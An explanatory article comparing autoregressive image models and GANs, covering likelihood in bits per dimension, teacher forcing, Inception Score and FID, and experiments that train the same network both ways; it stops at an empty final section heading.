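# Why Autoregressive Image Models Score Well on Likelihood but Produce Less Realistic Samples than GANs

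## How do autoregressive image models and GANs work, and how is each scored?

A generative image model is a neural network that learns from a collection of pictures and then produces new pictures of the same kind. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, divides the field into five families, of which two concern the present subject. An autoregressive model generates an image one element at a time, each conditioned on the elements before it, and yields an exact probability for any image. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns a vector of random numbers into a complete image in one pass, and learns through a contest with a second network that classifies images as real or generated. (Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps, belong to a third family and underlie many of today's text-to-image systems.)

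Starting in 2016, PixelRNN and PixelCNN, autoregressive models from Google DeepMind, set records for likelihood. Likelihood here is the probability a model assigns to images outside its training set. But their samples looked less realistic than those of GANs, which generally had no likelihood to report. What each score measures depends on how each model works.

### One colour value at a time

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. An image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in the standard test collection CIFAR-10, therefore contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. That allows 256 to the power 3,072 different images, far too many for any table of probabilities. The chain rule of probability gets round this: the probability of several things together equals the probability of the first, times that of the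 second given the first, and so on. Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, apply it to an image $\mathbf{x}$ of $n \times n$ pixels:

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n^2} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Each factor then splits into three, one per colour channel:

$$p(x_i \mid \mathbf{x}_{<i}) = p(x_{i,R} \mid \mathbf{x}_{<i})\; p(x_{i,G} \mid \mathbf{x}_{<i}, x_{i,R})\; p(x_{i,B} \mid \mathbf{x}_{<i}, x_{i,R}, x_{i,G})$$

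Here $\mathbf{x}_{<i}$ is the prefix, meaning all the pixels before pixel $i$, which are already fixed when the model predicts pixel $i$. The factorisation is exact for every distribution of images and assumes nothing about which pixels depend on which, so any error comes from the network that estimates the factors.

The chain rule works in any order, and PixelRNN uses raster order, which runs left to right along each row, starting from the top. For each colour value, the network outputs 256 probabilities that sum to one, using a softmax. Earlier models had mostly fitted smooth curves over a continuous range of intensities. The softmax has no built-in information that intensity 51 lies next to 52, but it can put high probability on two distant values and almost none between them. This is useful because a pixel at the edge of an animal may be dark fur or bright sky but is rarely the average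 of the two. On CIFAR-10, the same recurrent network scored 3.06 with a softmax and 3.22 with a mixture of continuous densities, in a unit (explained below) where lower is better.

PixelRNN and PixelCNN use the prefix differently when making a prediction. PixelRNN has up to twelve recurrent layers, which carry a running summary from one position to the next. One version processes the image row by row and uses a roughly triangular region above the current pixel; a slower version processes it along the diagonals and uses the whole prefix. PixelCNN instead has fifteen convolutional layers, which compute the features at each position from a small window around it. An ordinary window would include pixels that come later in raster order, so PixelCNN masks them by multiplying their weights by zero. The mask in the first layer also blocks the current colour value so that it isn't used to predict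 itself. Masks in later layers can let that channel's features through, because those features already depend only on earlier values.

PixelCNN was faster than PixelRNN, but its stacked windows covered a limited area and its likelihood was somewhat worse. In *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders*, van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues (2016) traced part of the problem to a blind spot. With 3 by 3 windows, masking hid up to a quarter of the region the network should have covered, to the right of the current pixel in the rows above. Their Gated PixelCNN removed the blind spot by running two stacks of convolutions, one for the rows above and one for the current row so far. It also adopted a multiplicative gate from recurrent networks. Its likelihood was close to PixelRNN's on CIFAR-10 and better on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, with less than half the training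 time.

### Training on real pixels, generating from its own

During training, the network receives a complete real image, so every prefix contains only true values. One pass through PixelCNN produces an array of $N \times N \times 3 \times 256$ numbers, which gives 256 probabilities for each colour value in the image. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the true value at each position. If the network gives the true value at position 100 a tiny probability, the prediction at position 101 is unaffected, because its prefix still contains the true value.

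This procedure is teacher forcing. Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel Scheduled Sampling*, trace it to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser and write its objective as follows (leaving out any caption or other side input):

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log p_\theta\left(y^i_t \mid y^i_{1:t-1}\right)$$

The outer sum runs over the $N$ training examples, the inner sum runs over the $T_i$ positions in each example, and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. Every $y$ to the right of the conditioning bar comes from the data. Adding the log factors over all positions gives the log-probability of the whole image, so teacher forcing is maximum likelihood training, which chooses the parameters that give the training data the highest likelihood.

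During generation, no real image supplies the earlier values, so the program draws the first red value at random according to the 256 probabilities, feeds it back into the network, draws the first green value, feeds that back, and continues. A CIFAR-sized image takes 3,072 draws, one after another, whereas a GAN produces all its pixels at once. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, called sequential generation the main drawback of autoregressive models and pointed to WaveNet, an autoregressive model of sound, which needed two minutes of computation for one second of audio.

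Autoregressive models are scored much as they are trained. The network receives a real test image and assigns a probability to each true pixel value, given the real values before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the image's likelihood. Because the model generates no pixels during scoring, likelihood doesn't measure errors that may arise when the model has to continue from its own pixels.

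Teacher forcing is still in use. *Rethinking Training Dynamics in Scale-wise Autoregressive Generation* (2025) describes it as typical for models that predict a coarse version of an image and then successively finer ones. During training, these models predict the finer versions from the true coarse ones. Some recent models also still predict images pixel by pixel. For example, *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) uses Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to predict the next pixel of 32 by 32 images.

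### Bits per dimension

The probability of a particular image is an absurdly small number, so researchers report its negative logarithm, the negative log-likelihood, averaged over unseen test images. Logarithms to base 2 give an answer in bits. Dividing by the number of colour values makes images of different sizes easier to compare, and the result is bits per dimension:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\mathbf{x})}{3n^2}$$

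If a model has learned nothing and gives each of the 256 intensities the same probability, each colour value takes $-\log_2(1/256) = 8$ bits to encode. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 colour values, so it takes 3,072 × 8 = 24,576 bits, and dividing by 3,072 gives 8.00 bits per dimension. Software usually works in natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. The same image then takes about 17,035 nats, and dividing by 3,072 and by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, gives the same 8.00 bits per dimension.

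The following test scores on CIFAR-10 come from the two 2016 DeepMind papers. The last two columns follow by arithmetic.

| Model | Bits per dimension | Bits per image | Typical probability given to the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 8.00 | 24,576 | 1 in 256 |
| Multivariate Gaussian | 4.70 | 14,438 | 1 in 26 |
| PixelCNN | 3.14 | 9,646 | 1 in 8.8 |
| PixelRNN, row version | 3.07 | 9,431 | 1 in 8.4 |
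| Gated PixelCNN | 3.03 | 9,308 | 1 in 8.2 |
| PixelRNN, diagonal version | 3.00 | 9,216 | 1 in 8 |

The small gaps near the bottom correspond to large differences in probability. The diagonal PixelRNN scores 0.14 bits per dimension better than PixelCNN, or 430 bits per image, so it gives a test image 2^430 times as much probability on (geometric) average.

Bits per dimension also measures how far a model can compress images. A model that assigns an image the probability $p$ can be used to compress it losslessly into about $-\log_2 p$ bits. At 3.00 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image shrinks from 3,072 bytes to 1,152. According to the tutorial *Tips for Training Likelihood Models* (2019), the file formats PNG and WebP need about 5.87 and 4.61 bits per colour value on the same images, and the best model of mid-2019 needed 2.80.

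The tutorial also gives an extreme example of why the test images must be new. A model that memorised CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and gave each a probability of 1/50,000 would need only 15.6 bits to encode a whole training image, or about 0.005 bits per dimension. It would give any other image zero probability, so encoding that image would take infinitely many bits.

Some models need an adjustment before they can be included in this comparison. A normalizing flow, an invertible network that generates an image in one pass and gives its exact likelihood, treats colour values as continuous and so outputs a density. Because a density has no upper limit, a continuous model could reach an arbitrarily high score by placing ever narrower spikes on the whole numbers 0 to 255. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains the usual remedy, which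 is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every colour value before scoring. It shows that the average log-density on the noisy data can never exceed the log-likelihood of a corresponding discrete model on the original data. The continuous model's published figure is therefore, if anything, slightly unfavourable to it.

### What maximum likelihood minimises

Likelihood is also a measure of distance between two distributions. Let $P$ be the distribution of real images and $Q$ the model's. The forward KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) averages, over real images, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

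$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(\mathbf{x})}{Q(\mathbf{x})}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim P}\left[-\log Q(\mathbf{x})\right] - H(P)$$

The forward KL is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The first term on the right is the average negative log-likelihood. The second, $H(P)$, is the entropy of the data, the number of bits that even a perfect model would need, and it does not depend on the model. Lowering the negative log-likelihood therefore lowers the forward KL by the same amount. Goodfellow adds that the equivalence is also exact for a finite training set if $P$ is the distribution that puts all its weight on the training examples.

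Suppose a black-or-white pixel is black half the time, but the model gives black a probability of 3/4. The pixel's entropy is 1 bit. The model's average negative log-likelihood is half of $\log_2(4/3)$ plus half of $\log_2 4$, about 1.21 bits. The forward KL is the difference, 0.21 bits.

The entropy of photographs is unknown, so a score of 3.00 bits per dimension does not show how far a model is from perfect. The difference between two models' scores is still a true difference in forward KL, because the unknown entropy cancels. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents forward KL as a standard training objective and stresses that swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a different quantity, the reverse KL, which is an average over the model's own samples and penalises different mistakes.

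### The GAN game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed a way to train a generator without computing any probability of an image. The generator $G$ is a network that takes a vector of random noise $z$ and outputs an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the real data. The two networks pull one quantity in opposite directions:

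$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim P}[\log D(\mathbf{x})] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training alternates between the discriminator $D$ and the generator $G$. The algorithm first adjusts $D$ to better separate a batch of real images from a batch of generated ones. It then draws fresh noise and adjusts $G$ so that $D$ scores the generated images higher. The generator receives no real images and learns only from the discriminator's response. Early on, the discriminator rejects the generator's crude output with near certainty, so the second term is nearly flat and provides almost no gradient for training $G$. *Generative Adversarial Nets* therefore recommends training $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same solution but a much steeper slope at the start.

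In theory, for a fixed generator with distribution $Q$, the best possible discriminator outputs $P(\mathbf{x}) / (P(\mathbf{x}) + Q(\mathbf{x}))$. With this discriminator, the generator's objective becomes $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $P$ and $Q$, which is the average of the KL divergences from $P$ and from $Q$ to an even mixture of the two. This divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $Q$ equals $P$, and the best discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every input.

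The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator trained to its optimum at every step, and neither holds in practice. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) give a small example of how training can fail to converge. If one player adjusts $x$ to minimise $xy$ while the other adjusts $y$ to minimise $-xy$, gradient descent circles the solution at $x = y = 0$ without settling there. They also point out that GANs lack an objective for comparing models. Each network's loss depends on its current opponent, so a generator may have a low loss because its discriminator is weak.

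An ordinary GAN can't be scored directly by likelihood. Its generator turns random noise into images, which defines a distribution over images but gives no formula for the probability of any one of them. Computing the probability of a given photograph would require finding every noise vector that produces it and working out how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around each one. Normalizing flows make this calculation possible by using invertible networks, but an ordinary GAN generator doesn't have to be invertible. The noise vector also usually has fewer entries than the image. In that case, the generator's outputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface in the space of images, so they have no density over the full space.

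The 2014 paper approximated likelihood with a Parzen window estimate. This method generates many samples, places a small Gaussian bump on each, and scores test images under the sum of the bumps. The paper cautioned that the method performs poorly in high dimensions. Theis and colleagues found an example on handwritten digits, where it scored a simple clustering model above the true distribution, at 313 nats to 243 (higher is better). Other approximations exist, but according to *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023), they have strong limitations and are little used.

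### Scoring the samples

GAN researchers turned to scores that need only generated images. The two usual scores pass these images through Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception Score. For each generated image $\mathbf{x}$ the classifier returns a set of label probabilities $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$. Averaging these over all generated images gives the overall spread of labels $p(y)$. The score is

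$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(y \mid \mathbf{x}) \,\|\, p(y)\right)\right]\right)$$

and higher is better. It rewards images that the classifier labels with confidence, provided that the labels vary across the set. Suppose every image receives one label with certainty and the labels spread evenly over ten classes: each KL term is $\log 10$ and the score is 10. A generator that produces nothing but flawless pictures of one dog breed scores 1, the minimum, because each image's labels match the overall spread. So does a generator of mush that leaves the classifier equally undecided about every image. Real CIFAR-10 images score 11.31 in the measurements of Duckworth and colleagues, slightly more than the collection's ten classes, which is possible because the classifier sorts them into ImageNet's far more numerous ones.

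The Inception Score's inventors recommended computing it on about 50,000 samples, because it partly measures variety. They also compared it with human judgment. Online workers shown an equal mix of real and generated CIFAR-10 images correctly labeled 78.7% of them as real or generated. When the generated images came only from the top 1% by Inception Score, accuracy fell to 71.4%.

One omission is plain from the formula: real images appear nowhere in it. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, repaired this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. They ran the training images through Inception and recorded the activations of its last pooling layer, a late stage in the network that summarises an image in a list of features. They did the same with 50,000 generated images. For each set they computed the mean of the features (a vector $m$)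 and their covariance (a matrix $C$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together). Treating both sets as Gaussian, they took the squared Fréchet distance between the two:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscript $w$ marks the real images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Generated images can therefore have a bad FID because they look wrong on average or because they vary too little or too much.

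Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of faces with Gaussian noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, or black and white specks, or by mixing in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily as each kind of damage increased, whereas the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or sometimes moved the wrong way. For scale, the better of their two GAN designs reached an FID of 24.8 on CIFAR-10.

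Both sample-quality scores can also be computed for autoregressive models. Duckworth and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, although drawing the 50,000 samples is slow. The two families can therefore always be compared on sample quality, but usually not on bits per dimension, because a GAN has no such score.

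## Did likelihood and sample quality really rank the models differently?

Between 2016 and 2019, autoregressive models had the best likelihoods on CIFAR-10, but most GANs had better sample scores. The two kinds of score therefore did rank the families differently. However, researchers compiled the rankings separately, from networks of different designs, and the GANs had no likelihood scores. Experiments that trained the same network both by maximum likelihood and adversarially give stronger evidence.

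### The likelihood record

Van den Oord and colleagues compared PixelRNN with four earlier models on CIFAR-10. The best of these, a recurrent autoregressive model called RIDE, scored 3.47 bits per dimension. The diagonal PixelRNN scored 3.00, a large improvement, and little of it came from memorising, since the same model scored 2.93 on its training images. Among their own models, those that could use more of the preceding pixels scored better. Adding layers also helped, and the row version improved from 3.30 with one recurrent layer to 3.06 with twelve on held-out images.

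According to *Autoregressive Models* (Dalal, Li and Taori, 2019), a series of modifications had brought the best reported score down to 2.85 by October 2019, though *Tips for Training Likelihood Models* had listed a 2.80 a few months earlier. Diffusion models then took the record.

| Year | Model | Type | Bits per dimension, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | NICE | Normalizing flow | 4.48 |
| 2014 | Deep GMMs | Layered Gaussian mixture | 4.00 |
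| 2015 | Deep Diffusion | Diffusion | 4.20 |
| 2015 | RIDE | Autoregressive | 3.47 |
| 2016 | PixelRNN, diagonal version | Autoregressive | 3.00 |
| 2019 | Best known to Dalal and colleagues | Autoregressive | 2.85 |
| 2021 | VDM | Diffusion | 2.65 |
| 2025 | W-PCDM | Diffusion | 2.35 |

The 2025 entry is W-PCDM, from *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025). It uses a wavelet transform to split an image into a coarse version and several layers of finer detail, then models each layer given the coarser ones. The transform neither stretches nor squeezes the space of images, so the probability of the layers together equals the probability of the image. At 2.35 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image would take up about 902 bytes, against 1,152 at PixelRNN's 3.00. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with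 Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) reports that W-PCDM came close to this in an actual lossless compression test, at 2.37 bits per dimension.

Progress on ImageNet is harder to judge. PixelRNN scored 3.86 on 32 by 32 images and 3.63 on 64 by 64, and no earlier results existed for comparison. Shen and colleagues report 3.01 and 2.91 at the same sizes, but their 32 by 32 images come from a newer release of the dataset, which shrinks the photographs differently. In their comparison, the diffusion model i-DODE scores 3.69 on the original release and 3.44 on the newer one, so part of the apparent progress comes from easier test images. Van den Oord and colleagues had already attributed ImageNet's higher scores partly to its sharper images, because blur makes neighbouring pixels easier to predict.

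Their paper also contains an early sign that models with similar likelihoods can differ in sample quality. On 64 by 64 ImageNet, they trained an ordinary PixelRNN and a multi-scale one, which first generates a small image and then a full-sized image conditioned on it. The two had similar likelihoods, but the multi-scale samples looked more coherent as whole pictures. The researchers judged this by eye and did not compute a sample score.

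### The sample scores

In *Autoregressive Quantile Networks for Generative Modeling*, Ostrovski, Dabney and Munos (2018) report sample scores for both autoregressive models and GANs. They studied PixelIQN, a PixelCNN with a different training loss, and trained an ordinary Gated PixelCNN as a baseline. They also listed scores for three GANs. DCGAN is an early convolutional design. WGAN replaces the discriminator with a critic, a network that estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn the generated distribution into the real one. WGAN-GP changes WGAN's training rule to make training more stable.

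| Model | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 (higher is better) | FID, CIFAR-10 (lower is better) | Inception Score, ImageNet 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 3.82 | – | – |
| DCGAN | 6.4 | 37.11 | 7.89 |
| WGAN-GP | 6.5 | 36.4 | – |
| PixelCNN | 4.60 | 65.93 | 7.16 |
| PixelIQN | 5.29 | 49.46 | 8.68 |

On CIFAR-10, DCGAN and WGAN-GP clearly beat PixelCNN on both scores, but the original WGAN has a lower Inception Score than PixelCNN. On ImageNet, the gap between DCGAN and PixelCNN is small, and a PixelCNN given the class label as an extra input scores 8.33, above DCGAN.

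This comparison is loose for several reasons. The networks differ in size and design as well as in how they were trained. Ostrovski and colleagues took the DCGAN and WGAN results from earlier papers. They computed FID for their own models from 10,000 samples instead of the usual 50,000, which tends to raise FID. But they also chose PixelCNN's training settings by FID after trying 500 configurations, which should have helped it. The table also has no likelihoods. The GANs don't provide them, and the paper gives none for its PixelCNN, although the same design had scored 3.03 bits per dimension in 2016.

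Dalal and colleagues trained a WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 and scored its samples with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. Real test images scored 2.92 bits per dimension and the GAN's samples scored 6.52, although the researchers could not tell the samples from real images by eye. During the GAN's training, its Inception Score rose steadily, while the PixelCNN++ score of its samples barely moved. This experiment measures the probability that an autoregressive model assigns to a GAN's images, not the GAN's own likelihood, which is the probability that the GAN assigns to real images.

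Diffusion models allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can compute both scores for the same model (the likelihood usually as a bound). Shen and colleagues list twelve results on CIFAR-10 with both figures. The three best FIDs, 2.37, 2.42 and 2.95, belong to the models with the three worst likelihoods, at 3.44, 10.31 and 3.38 bits per dimension. The worst FID, 17.62, belongs to a model with one of the best likelihoods, 2.55. The rank correlation across all twelve is about −0.65, so models with better likelihoods tended to have worse FIDs. These models also differ in design, but two of the twelve results come from W-PCDM. The training loss of a diffusion model is a sum over noise levels, and researchers can choose the weight on each level. W-PCDM scored 2.35 bits and an FID of 6.23 with weights chosen for likelihood, and 10.31 bits and an FID of 2.42 with weights chosen for image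 quality. The second version assigns real images a lower probability than a uniform guess, which scores 8 bits, yet its samples are much closer to real images by FID than the first version's.

The trade-off was still a problem in late 2025, when Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues eased it in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*. They used a model trained for image quality for the noisier steps of generation, then switched to a model trained for likelihood for the last, nearly noiseless steps. On CIFAR-10 and 32 by 32 ImageNet, the combination matched or beat each model on both likelihood and image quality.

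### Estimating a GAN's likelihood

Comparisons lacked likelihoods for GANs, so researchers tried to estimate them. The Parzen window estimate was already known to be unreliable. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (Wu, Burda and colleagues, 2016) used a much more accurate estimate to compare training methods on a fixed network.

They trained decoders, networks that turn a noise vector into an image in one pass, on MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They used a small decoder with 10 noise values and a large one with 50. They trained each size as a GAN, as a variational autoencoder (VAE), which maximises a lower bound on likelihood, and as a generative moment matching network (GMMN), which adjusts the decoder until statistics of its samples match those of the data.

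Since decoders with so few noise values have no density over the full space of images, Wu and colleagues assumed that each output pixel carries Gaussian noise of a fixed width. The likelihood of a test image $\mathbf{x}$ is then an average over all noise vectors $\mathbf{z}$:

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \int p(\mathbf{z})\, p(\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{z})\, d\mathbf{z}$$

The obvious method is to draw many noise vectors at random and average $p(\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{z})$. This is the Parzen window estimate in another form, and it fails because almost no random $\mathbf{z}$ produces an image close to $\mathbf{x}$. Annealed importance sampling gets to the useful noise vectors gradually. It starts from random vectors and moves through a series of target distributions,

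$$f_t(\mathbf{z}) = p(\mathbf{z})\, p(\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{z})^{\beta_t}$$

with $\beta_t$ rising from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps. At $\beta = 0$ the test image has no influence, and at $\beta = 1$ the distribution favours vectors that reproduce it. At each step the algorithm multiplies a running weight by $f_t(\mathbf{z})/f_{t-1}(\mathbf{z})$ and then nudges $\mathbf{z}$ towards the new target. The average of the final weights is an unbiased estimate of $p(\mathbf{x})$.

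Wu and colleagues checked the method on images that the models had generated. The true noise vector is known for these images, so the procedure can also run backwards, which gives an upper bound as well as the usual lower bound. The two bounds were within 1.6 nats for five of the six networks and within about 10 nats for the large GAN. These gaps are tiny compared with the differences between models. The table gives average log-likelihoods on test images in nats, where higher is better.

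| Training method | Small decoder | Large decoder | Large decoder, Parzen estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 705 | 991 | 351 |
| GAN | 329 | 627 | 300 |
| GMMN | 347 | 593 | 277 |

With the large decoder, the VAE beat the GAN by 364 nats, or about 0.67 bits per pixel. The Parzen estimates in the last column shrink that gap to 51 nats. They also rank the large VAE below the small one, which got 409 by the same method, although the large VAE's true likelihood was nearly 300 nats higher.

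The GAN had not simply memorised its training digits. The large GAN's log-likelihood was only 21 nats higher on training images than on test images, whereas the VAE's was 307 nats higher. The GAN produced digits in uneven proportions, with 37 ones and a single two in a set of 100 samples. But generating a digit ten times too rarely lowers the log-likelihood of that digit's images by at most $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, so uneven proportions can't account for a gap of 364 nats. When Wu and colleagues looked for noise vectors that would reproduce particular digits, the GANs failed to reproduce some, even from the training set, while the VAEs reproduced nearly all of them.

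The researchers also could not tell the small GAN's digits from the large GAN's by eye, although the two models' likelihoods differed by almost 300 nats. The paper therefore shows that a GAN's likelihood can be far worse than its samples suggest. It does not include a separate measure of sample quality, so it can't show that the GAN produced better images than the VAE. Its likelihoods also depend on the assumed Gaussian noise. Wu and colleagues tested other forms of noise, which improved every model's likelihood, but not by enough to close the gap.

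### One network trained both ways

Normalizing flows remove the need for assumed noise, because their likelihood is exact, and they can also serve as a GAN's generator. Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, took advantage of this to train the same network by maximum likelihood, by adversarial training, and by a mixture of the two:

$$\min_G \max_D \; V(G, D) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim P}\left[-\log Q(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

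Here $V$ is the adversarial objective, which they took from WGAN-GP, $Q$ is the generator's distribution, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on likelihood. At $\lambda = 0$ the network trains purely as a GAN, and at very large $\lambda$ purely by maximum likelihood. On CIFAR-10 they used the flow Real NVP with $\lambda = 1$, and on MNIST they used NICE, a simpler flow, with $\lambda = 0.1$. For MNIST they replaced the Inception Score with the MODE score, a similar measure that uses a digit classifier and also compares the mix of digits in the samples with the mix in the real data.

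| Training objective | CIFAR-10, bits per dimension (lower is better) | CIFAR-10, Inception Score | MNIST, log-likelihood in nats (higher is better) | MNIST, MODE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.54 | 2.92 | 3,335 | 7.42 |
| Adversarial | 8.53 | 5.76 | 1,604 | 9.24 |
| Hybrid | 4.21 | 3.90 | 3,343 | 9.37 |

On CIFAR-10, likelihood and Inception Score gave opposite rankings of two models, one trained only by maximum likelihood and the other only adversarially. Adversarial training nearly doubled the Inception Score but made the likelihood worse than that of a uniform guess. The architecture and data were the same, so network design can't explain the reversal, though some settings, such as the batch size, differed between the runs. As adversarial training went on, the Inception Score rose and the likelihood steadily worsened on both training and validation images. Under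 maximum likelihood, the Inception Score improved gradually along with the likelihood.

The hybrid results show that likelihood and sample quality need not conflict completely. On MNIST, the hybrid model narrowly had the best scores on both. On CIFAR-10, it scored between the models trained on each objective alone. Grover and colleagues describe its CIFAR-10 likelihood as only slightly worse than that of maximum likelihood training, but this understates the gap. The difference is 0.67 bits per dimension, more than the improvement from RIDE in 2015 to the best autoregressive score that Dalal and colleagues knew of in 2019.

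Another of their experiments shows that a high Inception Score alone doesn't mean a model has learned the distribution of images. They built a crude model by placing a Gaussian bump on every training image. When the bumps were narrow, its samples were almost copies of the training images, and its Inception Score exceeded the adversarially trained flow's best. For some bump widths, it beat that flow on likelihood as well. The flow's Inception Score of 5.76 is still a fair sign that its images look better than those of the same flow trained by maximum likelihood.

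### Samples on a thin surface

In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained Real NVPs with 7, 13 and 19 invertible transformations on 32 by 32 photographs of celebrities' faces, each by both maximum likelihood and WGAN. They traced the adversarially trained models' worse-than-uniform likelihood to the shape of the distribution that the generator learns.

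They judged the faces from the WGAN versions more coherent. The difference was plainest in the shallowest network, which learned only locally realistic patches when trained by maximum likelihood but produced recognisable faces when trained as a WGAN. However, the WGAN versions had worse likelihoods. On real faces, they did worse than a uniform guess, which scores 8 bits per dimension. All 19,867 validation images received low probabilities, so a few outliers did not cause the poor result.

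The most telling measurement was the likelihood each model gave its own samples. The deepest flow trained by maximum likelihood gave real validation images 4.27 bits per dimension and its own samples almost the same, 4.35. The one trained as a WGAN gave its own samples −1.12 bits. A negative value is possible because a flow outputs a density, which can exceed 1. If a model spread its probability evenly over a range of intensities for each colour value, an average of 4.35 bits would correspond to a range of $2^{4.35}$, or about 20 of the 256 intensity steps, and −1.12 bits to $2^{-1.12}$, or less than half of one step. The flow trained as a WGAN therefore concentrates its samples in an extremely small volume.

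The flow's likelihood formula shows why this hurts real images. If the generator turns the noise vector $\mathbf{z}$ into the image $\mathbf{x}$, then

$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) = \log p(\mathbf{z}) - \log \left| \det \frac{\partial \mathbf{x}}{\partial \mathbf{z}} \right|$$

The determinant measures how much the network stretches or squeezes space around that point. Suppose a generator takes two noise values from a standard normal distribution and outputs $(z_1,\, 0.01 z_2)$. It squeezes the second direction by a factor of 100, which raises the density of its own samples by the same factor and their log-likelihood by 4.6 nats. But it could produce a real data point whose second coordinate is 0.1 only from $z_2 = 10$, which is ten standard deviations from the mean and lowers the log-likelihood by $10^2/2 = 50$ nats. The point is close to the samples in ordinary distance, but its log-likelihood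 is very low. A real image has thousands of dimensions in which this can happen.

Danihelka and colleagues found both signs of squeezing in their networks. The matrix of derivatives $\partial \mathbf{x}/\partial \mathbf{z}$ of the WGAN generator had a low rank, so small changes to the noise moved the image in only a few directions. When they ran real faces backwards through this generator, the first two noise values had standard deviations of 3.95 and 8.96, compared with an expected 1 for the generator's own samples. The flow trained by maximum likelihood gave 1.06 and 1.03. Training with the original GAN objective also produced nearly infinite negative log-likelihoods, so the problem was not specific to WGAN's objective.

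This explanation also affects how to read the MNIST estimates by Wu and colleagues. They assumed Gaussian noise, which gives a thin surface some thickness. Danihelka and colleagues point out that the method therefore could not have revealed how thin the surface was. The exact densities in *Flow-GAN* suggest that this matters. In that paper, maximum likelihood beat adversarial training on MNIST by about 1,730 nats, while the gap between Wu and colleagues' VAE and GAN was 364 nats. The networks in the two papers differ, however.

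So part of the GANs' poor likelihood comes from something viewers can't see. A sample can look like a face even if the surface it lies on slightly misses every real photograph. Adding a likelihood term to the WGAN objective seems to correct much of this. In the same paper, the shallowest flow trained on both objectives had a likelihood not much worse than with maximum likelihood alone, and its faces were more coherent.

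### Models that generate in one pass

Exposure bias is an obvious possible cause of PixelCNN's weaker samples. An autoregressive model is trained on prefixes from real images, but when sampling it must continue prefixes it generated itself. One odd pixel could make the next prediction worse, and such errors could build up over the 3,072 steps needed to generate a CIFAR-10 image.

Real NVP transforms a noise vector into an entire image at once, so it has no pixel-by-pixel prefix. Maximum likelihood training still gave it a good likelihood and poor samples, while adversarial training gave the same network good samples and a poor likelihood. The gap can therefore arise without exposure bias.

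A flow may have a mild version of the same problem. Each layer of Real NVP leaves some of the values unchanged and uses them to shift and scale the rest. Those unchanged values come from a real image in training but from the model's own noise in sampling. However, the shallowest flow of Danihelka and colleagues had the least coherent samples when trained by maximum likelihood, even though it has only 7 such transformations in which errors could build up. Adding transformations improved the likelihood and also brought the samples closer to real faces, as measured by a separate critic that was not used to train the generators.

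The one-pass results don't show how much exposure bias adds in PixelCNN itself, but a rough comparison across papers suggests that it isn't the dominant problem. On CIFAR-10, the PixelCNN of Ostrovski and colleagues had an Inception Score of 4.60, while the Real NVP of Grover and colleagues, also trained by maximum likelihood, had 2.92. PixelCNN's design also has the better likelihood, 3.03 bits per dimension against 3.54. PixelCNN is ahead on both scores even though it builds on its own pixels, perhaps only because it is the stronger model.

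## How can a model have high likelihood and bad samples?

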